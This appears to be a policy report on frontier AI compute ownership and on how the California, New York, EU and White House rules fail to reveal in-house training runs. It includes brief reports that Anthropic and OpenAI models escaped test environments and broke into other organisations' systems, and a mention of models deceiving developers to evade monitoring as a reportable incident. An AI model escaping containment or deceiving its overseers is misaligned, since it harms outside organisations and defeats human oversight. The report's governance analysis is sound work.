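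Who owns the hardware Anthropic uses is clearer than how much it uses, because the company filed a detailed prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, and by 30 June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). An amended prospectus listed minimum payments to cloud providers of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic owes even for capacity it leaves idle (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). By 10 November its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*,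 2026).

Those contracts cover Anthropic's ordinary rentals and the New Carlisle cluster, and now a partner-owned cluster at Colossus 1 and probably another at an Amazon campus in Mississippi. They also include a newer arrangement, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes in detail.

Investors led by the asset manager Apollo lend up to $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to cover losses on most of the loans. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the sale of the machines.

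The buildings have separate owners. At five sites, project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers, which they lease to Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack leases the space to Anthropic and helps run it. Google has agreed to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's lease lasts ten years and allows two five-year extensions.

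A financing company owns the chips, a project company owns the building, Fluidstack leases the building, and Anthropic trains or runs its models there. This is close to the hard case for the 2024 proposal, in which a finance company buys chips and leases them to a developer. The deployment will also be large. A gigawatt would provide roughly as much compute as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025, assuming about 1,000 H100 equivalents per megawatt, which is Epoch AI's figure for Google's existing TPUs.

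It is still unclear whether Anthropic will own clusters itself. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's prospectus includes plans to set up its own data centers. But a developer can own a building and still lease the chips inside it.

### How much falls into each arrangement

The table shows roughly how much of each of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025 ran on chips owned by the developer or by others. Each total is the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates.

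| Arrangement | H100 equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental and partner-owned clusters | 3.1 million | About 50% |
| In-house (Google and Meta) | 2.5 million | About 40% |
| Self-owned (xAI) | 0.55 million | About 9% |

The in-house share is the least certain, because Google and Meta do not say how much of their compute goes to their AI divisions. With the others at their medians, the in-house share would be about 30 percent if both companies were at the low end of their intervals and about 53 percent if both were at the high end.

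Public data do not fully separate ordinary rental from partner-owned clusters, because the distinction depends on contracts that are mostly private. New Carlisle and Abilene together had about 720,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so partner-owned clusters made up at least 12 percent of the five developers' total. The share has very likely risen since, because Abilene has quadrupled in size and Anthropic has taken over Colossus 1.

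These figures are also shares of capacity, not of training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even a cluster built for training may do other work. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 GPUs. Developers seldom say where a particular run happened, so outsiders cannot work out what fraction of frontier training happens on owned machines. A company with access to several hardware arrangements could also move its next large run from one to another.

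### China

Chinese operators are much smaller, and the estimates for them are less certain. The best-documented site is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images of the cooling equipment that the campus was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with an interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

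Cottier and Bye put this at 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute. Epoch AI's later, higher figure for Colossus 2 lowers the share to 5 to 6 percent. The gap will probably not close soon, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects only 141,000 H100 equivalents there by early 2028.

Horinger is still large enough to matter for rules about frontier training. Its 81,000 H100 equivalents, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 90 days if the whole campus ran as one cluster. But Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many users, which would make Huawei as much a cloud provider as a developer there.

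Alibaba owns and uses a site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province. In its June 2026 list, Epoch AI put the site at about 130,000 H100 equivalents, which would make it larger than Horinger. Yet after a broad search in November, Cottier and Bye named only two other Chinese sites as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and neither was Zhangbei. Either Epoch AI has revised the Zhangbei figure downwards or the two estimates are inconsistent. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also runs its own data centers, but Epoch AI attributed no site to it in the June list.

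China's share of the world total also depends on the measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that machines in China had 15 percent of the total performance in a dataset of AI supercomputers, against about 75 percent for machines in the United States. The 5 percent estimate is based on sales rather than a list of known machines, and it counts chips by their owner's nationality, wherever the chips are. The difference between the two figures for China is therefore not evidence of a decline.

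### Where ownership is heading

In the United States, ownership has been moving towards the developers' partners. The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute has grown, and the one independent developer that owned most of its chips now belongs to a larger company that rents them to rival developers. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. In the TPU deal financed since then, however, Anthropic is leasing rather than buying.

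Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe that deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, by 2028. By comparison, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks total 15.7 gigawatts. If the platform grows as planned, companies that exist only to hold equipment and debt will own a large part of the hardware used to train frontier models.

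Some new clusters, however, may be company-owned. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is building a data center in Inner Mongolia and plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which cites people familiar with the plan. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each of these chips is equivalent to about half an H100, so the site would roughly match Horinger's present size. DeepSeek will own the cluster if it buys the chips rather than leasing them.

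The largest American sites may also shift towards in-house training. The record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024 and has passed back and forth among SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In June, Epoch AI projected that a Google site called Goodnight would reach 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027 and that Meta's Hyperion campus would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. But outside investors will own part of Hyperion through a joint venture or a special-purpose company, so a site where Meta trains its own models may legally belong to another company.

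## Does the gap matter if the owners of large clusters are already known?

The strongest objection to worrying about company-owned hardware is that customer-identification rules exist to discover unknown users, and the owners of frontier-scale clusters are already well known. A bank checks a new customer's identity because the customer could be anyone, but nobody needs to run that check on Google, Meta or SpaceX. Meta's engineers write articles about Prometheus, SpaceX describes its Memphis sites in securities filings, and Epoch AI publishes a list of 99 large data centers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House evidently knew which companies to invite, since the signatories were the five leading US developers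 and the main supplier of AI chips.

The objection gets stronger as clusters grow. A very large cluster costs billions of dollars, draws hundreds of megawatts and is visible in satellite images. If customer-identification rules extended to owners, Meta, for example, would have to certify that it is its own customer. If officials want to know what the company is training, they can ask it or pass a law requiring it to tell them.

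### What an owner's name leaves out

The owners of the largest clusters are known, but the objection is weaker for smaller ones. About 15,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, the threshold at which California and New York start to regulate a model. Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s is almost nine times as large. Epoch AI cannot name the owners of a significant minority of the world's AI compute, so some companies that could cross the legal threshold may not be well known. California's legislature warned in its findings (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

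Knowing who owns a cluster does not reveal what the company is training, how large the run is or when it began. Colossus 2 could be used to answer users' questions one week and to start a months-long training run the next, without changing owners. Public estimates of use, such as Epoch AI's wide range for Meta's AI division, are too rough to show when a single run starts.

Some proposals therefore cover how clusters are used as well as who owns them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists data center usage reports, risk assessments and advance approvals among the next steps for compute-based regulation.

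The difference matters in a halt. A government could send Meta an order knowing only that Meta owns Prometheus. To know whether the order had stopped anything, it would need to know whether a training run was under way and, if the order applied only above a certain size, how large the run was. It would also need to know this early, because a run using all of Colossus 2 at 40 percent of its top speed would pass 10^26 operations in about a day.

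A critic can accept all this and still see no need for customer-identification rules, because a law can require the developer to report. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that regulate developers directly, and the White House has a voluntary agreement.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to a "frontier developer", which the enacted text (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) defines as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because the developer's intentions also count, a company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a run it expects to exceed 10^26 operations.

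The company does not have to tell anyone that it has started training. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before making a new model available to third parties, sending the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, have to publish the framework and send the risk assessments.

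The framework is a standing document about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It must cover several activities before release, such as protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft, but it does not have to mention any particular training run. The report on an individual model is due when the developer deploys that model, and sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can test or help develop it does not count as deployment. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. Neither version of the report has to give the number of operations used in training, the training dates or the cluster.

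SB 53 covers models that a company keeps for itself. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These confidential summaries could reveal an unreleased model, but the requirement concerns a model's use, and a model still in training may not be in use yet.

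An incident report could reveal a training run sooner. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This could happen during training, but a model counts as a frontier model only once its training has used more than 10^26 operations, so the reporting duty may not cover an incident early in a run.

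The state might also hear from an employee. SB 53 protects certain staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that they have reasonable cause to believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A training run that shows no sign of danger would not give them such cause.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how later amendments replaced much of the text, including the definition of a covered model, with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

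According to Davis Polk, a law firm, developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on large developers. Much as in California, these duties concern the company, its safety practices and its models. Developers do not have to report when a training run begins or where the hardware is located.

The act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If SpaceX trained a model in Tennessee and used it only in its California offices, the state would have a weak claim to information about that model, even if SpaceX sold other models in New York.

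New York may ask for more later. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks, so it is used to requiring regular reports. It is uncertain whether its power covers reports on training runs.

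Both state laws also face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold and about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

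Those last words can move the deadline to before training ends, or even before it starts. According to Recital 112, in the act's explanatory preamble, large runs take considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it. Without this wording, the notice could easily come too late, because a run that used all of Colossus 2 would pass 10^25 operations in about two and a half hours, again at 40 percent of top speed.

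The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an estimate of its training compute. The developer must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the computational resources used for training, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model's "physical infrastructure", but these provisions do not require the developer to disclose where that infrastructure is or who owns it.

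The Commission can ask for further information, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that places a model on the EU market has the same duties whether it trained the model on its own chips in Ohio or on rented chips in Frankfurt.

That condition leaves out most models kept for internal use. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, a company's own model counts as on the market if the company builds it into a product. It generally does not count if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might use an unreleased model to write code for its next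 model, and it is debatable whether that work is "essential" to the products the developer sells.

### The dispute over the research exemption

Several hacking incidents have made a related question urgent, which is whether the act covers companies' tests of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption excludes such testing, according to the same article. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

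The lawyers can point to Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market. But the exclusion does not cover tests of a model already on sale, and it expressly leaves out "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model reached another company's servers. The companies could answer that the act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do outside a laboratory or simulation, and that they had meant to run a contained test.

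The outcome will also affect training, because the same exclusion covers development. If the exclusion is read broadly, the Commission would have little power over a model before its release, and a developer might even contest the duty to notify during training. The recital's remark about knowing in advance suggests that the drafters expected early notifications, at least for models headed for the market. A successful investigation would show that the act applies to some activity inside a company, but that alone would not require a developer to report a training run for a model it never intends to sell.

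### The White House Accord

Of these texts, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence expressly calls for controls during training. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Under the accord, Mascellino reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment". An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor should assess them independently. An independent board committee should receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

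Formally, this covers a run in progress and a model that never leaves the company. But the reports go to the board, and the accord does not require anyone to pass them to the government or call for disclosure of hardware. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of the practices.

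Each company has since promised to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor could therefore work for a long time before producing any finding, while a training run can finish in weeks.

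President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies face no penalty for breaking it. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although they own much of the hardware on which OpenAI and Anthropic depend, and Microsoft also trains its own models.

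A separate federal order from June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. Newsday reported that participation is voluntary. The review depends on a planned release, so it comes too late to reveal a training run in progress.

The table compares the four main texts.

| Text | Trigger | Timing | Models kept for internal use | Hardware |
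|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Standing framework; report on each model by deployment | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months, from large developers | No disclosure |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same model definition, with a link to New York | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California, if the link to New York exists | No disclosure |
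| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, for a model on or headed for the EU market | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, so possibly before or during training | Mostly outside the act | Compute, training time and energy on request; no location |
| White House Accord | Signing it | During training and deployment | Within the controls, but reports go to the board | No disclosure |

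### Registers of models

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments keep national registers of frontier models. Each entry would give the compute used in training, general information about the hardware, the security around the model and the results of any tests. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. The registers would not involve licences or mandatory safety standards, which the authors hope would keep the burden low.

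This would record more about hardware than any of the four texts does. But a developer would register a model only before public deployment, so the entry would describe a finished training run. To enforce registration, McKernon and colleagues would fine developers that failed to register and require outside companies to check that a model was on the register before using it. No outside company would make this check for a model that never leaves the company that trained it.

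The US Federal Select Agent Program, one of their own precedents, registers an activity rather than a product such as a model. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins must disclose which ones they will handle and who will have access, and the government inspects the laboratories to confirm this. A register of training runs that followed this pattern would have to record each run before it began.

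### A run in progress at Colossus 2

Suppose SpaceX starts a run of 10^27 operations at Colossus 2 on 1 February 2027. The run uses a tenth of the site at 40 percent of top speed, so it takes about 99 days and ends in the second week of May. SpaceX plans to use the model only internally for the rest of the year.

California already knows that SpaceX is a large frontier developer, because the company's AI unit trained Grok 4, and its safety framework is public. But SpaceX does not notify the state in February. If it assesses the risks of using the new model internally, California might receive a summary in the summer, after training has ended. New York probably learns nothing about the model unless SpaceX brings it into the state. SpaceX's board committee and external auditor may learn of the training run under the accord, but neither has to tell a public official.

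If SpaceX already plans to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should have a notification by mid-February. The Commission would then know that SpaceX expected to exceed 10^25 operations, but perhaps not that the run was a hundred times that size, and would have to ask for more detail. If SpaceX has no such plan, it can argue that it owes no notification.

A regulator relying on these duties alone would therefore know who SpaceX is, how it claims to manage risk and, at best, that a large model was on the way. It would not learn that the run was at Colossus 2, how many chips it occupied or how far it had got. The abandoned federal reporting duty of 2023 and the proposal of September 2024 came closer, since both called for developers to report directly on their training activities.

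SpaceX would have the same duties if it rented the machines, and no American rule in force would require the provider to report the training run either. But a government could then demand the provider's billing records. With its own chips, only SpaceX has the records.

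## Could a company be made to report on itself as if it were a customer?

A law could require it. The smallest available change would widen the definition of "compute provider" to include companies that supply compute to themselves. SpaceX would then have to keep records of its own training at Colossus 2, much as a cloud provider would for a customer. The government would get those records in a standard form, and a named person would be responsible for their accuracy. But all the information would still come from the company the rule is supposed to oversee.

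In 2023, Egan and Heim focused mainly on cloud companies, but suggested that it could also be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their internal AI use above a threshold, and called for more research. Heim and colleagues went further a year later, choosing the term "compute provider" over "cloud" partly to cover companies like Meta, which mostly supply compute to themselves. Neither paper describes the in-house duty in detail, but most of it can follow the duties they propose for cloud providers.

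### What the company would have to do

Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers collect a customer's name, proof of incorporation, list of directors, and beneficial owners' home addresses. Meta would learn nothing by collecting these facts about itself. The more useful duties concern what the customer does with the compute, and these have equivalents for a company using its own hardware.

| Duty | Cloud provider | Company training on its own chips |
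|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Identifies the customer and its owners | Names an executive who is responsible for each large run |
| Purpose | Asks the customer for a general description | Records what the run should produce and its planned size |
| Usage | Counts chip-hours, as it already does for billing | Counts the chip-hours that each run uses |
| Report | Tells the government about a customer's large run | Tells the government about its own large run |
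| Retention | Keeps records after the account closes | Keeps records after the run ends |

An in-house training run may not have the contract and account that a cloud customer has, so the law would have to make the company open something like an account for each large run before training starts. If the company had to name an executive, a penalty for false records could fall on the person who signed them.

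The company would also have to count each training run separately against the threshold. A cloud provider would add up all the compute a customer uses. Meta's AI division had more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 30 hours at 40 percent of top speed. If the threshold applied to the division's total use, Meta would cross it almost every day, and the government would learn very little from the reports.

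Self-reporting would let the company decide where one run ends and the next begins. It could stay below the threshold by calling an early stage of training an experiment, much as a cloud customer could split its work among providers. Even an honest company could find it hard to decide what to count, since Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training the final version. Counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, as California does, would reduce this discretion.

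Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. These would help little with a large in-house run. If SpaceX used a tenth of Colossus 2 for one run and counted every chip-hour as if the chip ran at top speed, the warnings would come after about two days and just over three. The run would reach 10^26 operations before the end of the fourth day.

A company knows about such a run well in advance. Egan and Heim expect most cloud customers to stay far below the threshold or to exceed it from the start, and they note that anyone who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate for them. Inside a company, someone also has to set the chips aside. The report could therefore be due when the company approves the run, with another due if the run grows well beyond its planned size.

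A duty to report in-house training would be easier to write than the cloud version in one respect, because the law would not have to define what a provider "knows" about a customer's work. SpaceX knows what it is training and could report the number of operations a run performed instead of an upper bound.

The company would still have trade secrets to protect. Heim and colleagues argue that in many cases a cloud provider should keep its records internally and release them only when the law requires it, though regulators might require it to report large training runs without being asked. A rule for in-house training could also separate the records a company must keep from those it must report.

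The US government would probably need new legal powers to do any of this. Egan and Heim thought the 2021 order on cloud customers might support part of their scheme, but that covering in-house use would likely take additional authority, and they suggested a new executive order. A statute would be harder to obtain, but it would also be harder to undo than an executive order like the 2023 one, which was revoked.

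### One company, both sets of records

When Anthropic trains a model at New Carlisle, Anthropic and Amazon each have records of the training. Heim and colleagues want the government to check the developer's report against the provider's records. When SpaceX trains on its own chips, it holds both sets of records, so the government can't check its report against another company's.

The second set of records is still worth having, because the engineers who run the cluster keep it for their own purposes and it might contradict what the AI unit reports. A false report would then require more people to cooperate. But both groups answer to the same executives, who could tell them to make their numbers match.

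Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. The strength of the incentive depends on what the company would lose by reporting honestly. If the report only adds an entry to a government file, SpaceX has little to gain by lying and risks a penalty. The temptation would be strongest during a halt, when the government most needs accurate information, because an honest report could end a training run on which the company had spent billions of dollars.

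An unrelated cloud provider also has a conflict of interest, since it wants to keep its customers, but it can often replace a customer. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, obtained a document in which a cloud company reasoned that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the partner's capacity or use it internally. It could not recover an investment in the partner so easily. A large shareholding is therefore probably a greater threat to honest reporting than a large cloud bill, at least while compute is scarce.

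### What the FTC learned about the partnerships

That document comes from an inquiry the FTC opened in January 2024, when it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the resulting staff report, draws on company submissions up to September 2024 and on later public information. It lists investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

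The developers agreed to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement that the staff call "circular spending". The cloud companies can therefore profit from the developers' success both as investors and as suppliers.

The companies also shared people and information. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. In at least one partnership, employees could spend most of their time working inside the other company. Cloud companies received confidential information about their partners' finances and computing needs, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning infrastructure.

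A provider this close to a developer could report on the developer's training with unusual accuracy. Unlike an ordinary provider, it might know about a run months before it began. It would also have more reason to keep quiet, and its staff would have many chances to agree on a story with the developer's staff.

The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they did not look into false reports about training. Their findings therefore show that the partners would have a motive and the means to collude, but give no evidence that any of them has done so.

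Some of the details are also out of date. Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the financial ties between Anthropic and its suppliers have grown. The FTC staff cited public reports that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. Anthropic now owes each of them more than $100 billion in minimum payments.

### Outside scrutiny

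Heim and colleagues propose several remedies for the conflict of interest, beginning with more outside scrutiny. Inspectors could make spot checks and compare a company's records with other evidence, such as its electricity use. Egan and Heim warn that a new regulator would know much less about the technology than the companies do. They recommend that it bring in outside experts, partly to keep it from adopting the industry's point of view.

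The partnership inquiry shows that an American agency can compel AI companies to hand over internal documents. But the FTC published its findings almost a year after issuing the orders. A similar inquiry could expose a false report from the previous year, but it would be too slow to catch one during the training run.

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) links the investigation to concern that AI could seriously harm people. It also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026). Even if the investigation uncovers something about training runs, it would not replace regular audits of compute records.

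Private auditors could work faster, but under the White House Accord each company hires its own, and an auditor paid by SpaceX has some reason to avoid a dispute with it. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and receiving the findings directly.

### Whistleblowers

Egan and Heim propose paying employees who report violations. They cite a precedent in banking, where a December 2022 law increased the rewards for successful tips about money laundering.

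Requiring a company to report on itself has a fair chance of working for large training runs. The company cannot easily hide a run from the people who build the model, assign the chips and maintain the cluster, and any of them could come forward. If a partner owns the cluster, employees of both companies might notice something wrong.

Employees at AI companies could tip off the regulator about a false report, but many own shares and so benefit from rapid progress. An engineer who maintains the machines may also not know what the company told the government. The law could address this by requiring the company to show its report to the staff who work on the training run. Even then, a tip might not arrive until after training ended, so the possibility of one would do more to discourage false reports than to stop a particular run.

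### How banking law treats affiliates

Heim and colleagues think governments may, in the longer term, need "prudential" rules, a term from bank regulation, to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. The Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)* (2002) details the restrictions American banks already face on doing business with related companies.

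A bank's affiliates include its parent company and other companies that the parent controls. Control can mean owning 25 percent of any class of a company's voting shares, choosing a majority of its directors, or having what the Federal Reserve Board finds to be a "controlling influence" over it. Someone who owns 25 percent of a company's equity is presumed to control it even if the shares carry no votes. Regulators can also treat a company as an affiliate if its relationship with the bank might lead the bank into bad deals.

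A bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with certain other dealings, may not normally exceed 10 percent of the bank's capital, or 20 percent for all affiliates combined. Loans to affiliates generally require collateral worth 100 to 130 percent of the loan, depending on the type of collateral. The bank's terms with affiliates, for services as well as loans, must also be at least as good for the bank as those it would get from an unrelated company.

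Parts of this would suit partner-owned clusters. The tests for control could help a regulator decide which partnerships need closer supervision, though it would have to look beyond voting shares, because Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic at the time of the FTC report. The rule on terms could become a duty to treat partners like unrelated customers. Amazon would then have to check Anthropic's use as carefully as any other customer's, and a regulator could compare Amazon's files on Anthropic with its files on other customers.

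Banking law also covers intermediaries. If a bank lends to an outsider who passes the money to one of the bank's affiliates, Federal Reserve rules treat the loan as a transaction with the affiliate. A compute rule could similarly require a provider to identify the developer that ends up using its chips, even when the developer gets access to them through another cloud company.

The comparison with Regulation W fails for in-house training, because the rule treats a bank and its operating subsidiaries as a single institution and so does not restrict dealings between them. Meta's AI division is in much the same position as an operating subsidiary when it trains on Prometheus. Meta could put its record-keepers in a separate office that answers directly to the board, but they would still not be independent of Meta.

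The two sets of rules would also serve different purposes. The restrictions protect banks from losses on deals with their affiliates, as the Federal Reserve explained when it adopted the regulation in December 2002, and limit how far affiliates can benefit from the federal safety net for banks. A bad loan to an affiliate hurts the bank, whereas a false compute report may not hurt the provider or the developer, so neither has a reason of its own to prevent one.

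Copying the numerical limits would not make sense either. Google DeepMind probably uses close to half of Google's working AI chips, so a 10 percent limit would take away most of the chips it uses, even if Google reported their use honestly.

### Limiting the partnerships themselves

Heim and colleagues also suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude, including through antitrust law. But antitrust law addresses harm to competition, so it could allow a partnership that produces false reports or block one that reports accurately.

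The evidence for an antitrust case was also thin when the staff report came out. The FTC staff said analysing the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work. Commissioner Ferguson voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible consequences. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called that section speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions.

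Limits on partnerships could make oversight harder. Forbidding Amazon to own shares in Anthropic would make Amazon a more credible source on Anthropic's training. But if the limits made it hard for developers to get large dedicated clusters, some might buy their own, leaving no outside provider to report on their training.

A government could go further and require the hardware and the developer to be in separate companies. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may do business on it. If Google had to move its chips into an independent company, DeepMind would become a customer of that company, which would have records of DeepMind's training. The new company could survive without DeepMind because it would have many other customers, but one formed from Meta's data centers would at first depend almost entirely on Meta. Splitting up companies this way would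 be far more drastic than the reporting rule it was meant to support.

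## How would a register of large clusters work?

A register of large clusters would require anyone with a large enough cluster of networked AI chips to report its existence, location and computing power to the government. The duty would depend on having the hardware, so it would apply to Meta and SpaceX as much as to Amazon. The United States came close to setting one up. President Biden ordered this reporting in October 2023, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

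### Reporting hardware instead of customers

Executive Order 14110 dealt with large-scale compute in two places. Section 4.2(c), the source of the training reports in the January 2024 cloud proposal, applied only when a foreign customer used an American provider. Section 4.2(a) applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale cluster (Federal Register, 2023). It required Commerce to make them report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

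Each of those verbs can apply to a company acting alone. Meta possesses Prometheus whether or not it has any customers there, so a register can cover the cluster even though there is no separate cloud provider to identify Meta as a customer.

The same section required reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The order used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. SpaceX would therefore report on both its hardware and its training, while Oracle would report only on the hardware at Abilene, because OpenAI does the training.

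Commerce began with a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law firm WSGR reported that September that major AI developers and compute providers had already responded. Their answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how fully they cover American clusters. A survey is also limited as a register because the government has to know whom to ask.

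### The September 2024 proposal

The proposed rule, which Commerce published in the Federal Register (2024), would have turned the survey into a standing duty. A US company or individual would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security, by email, if it did either of these things or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

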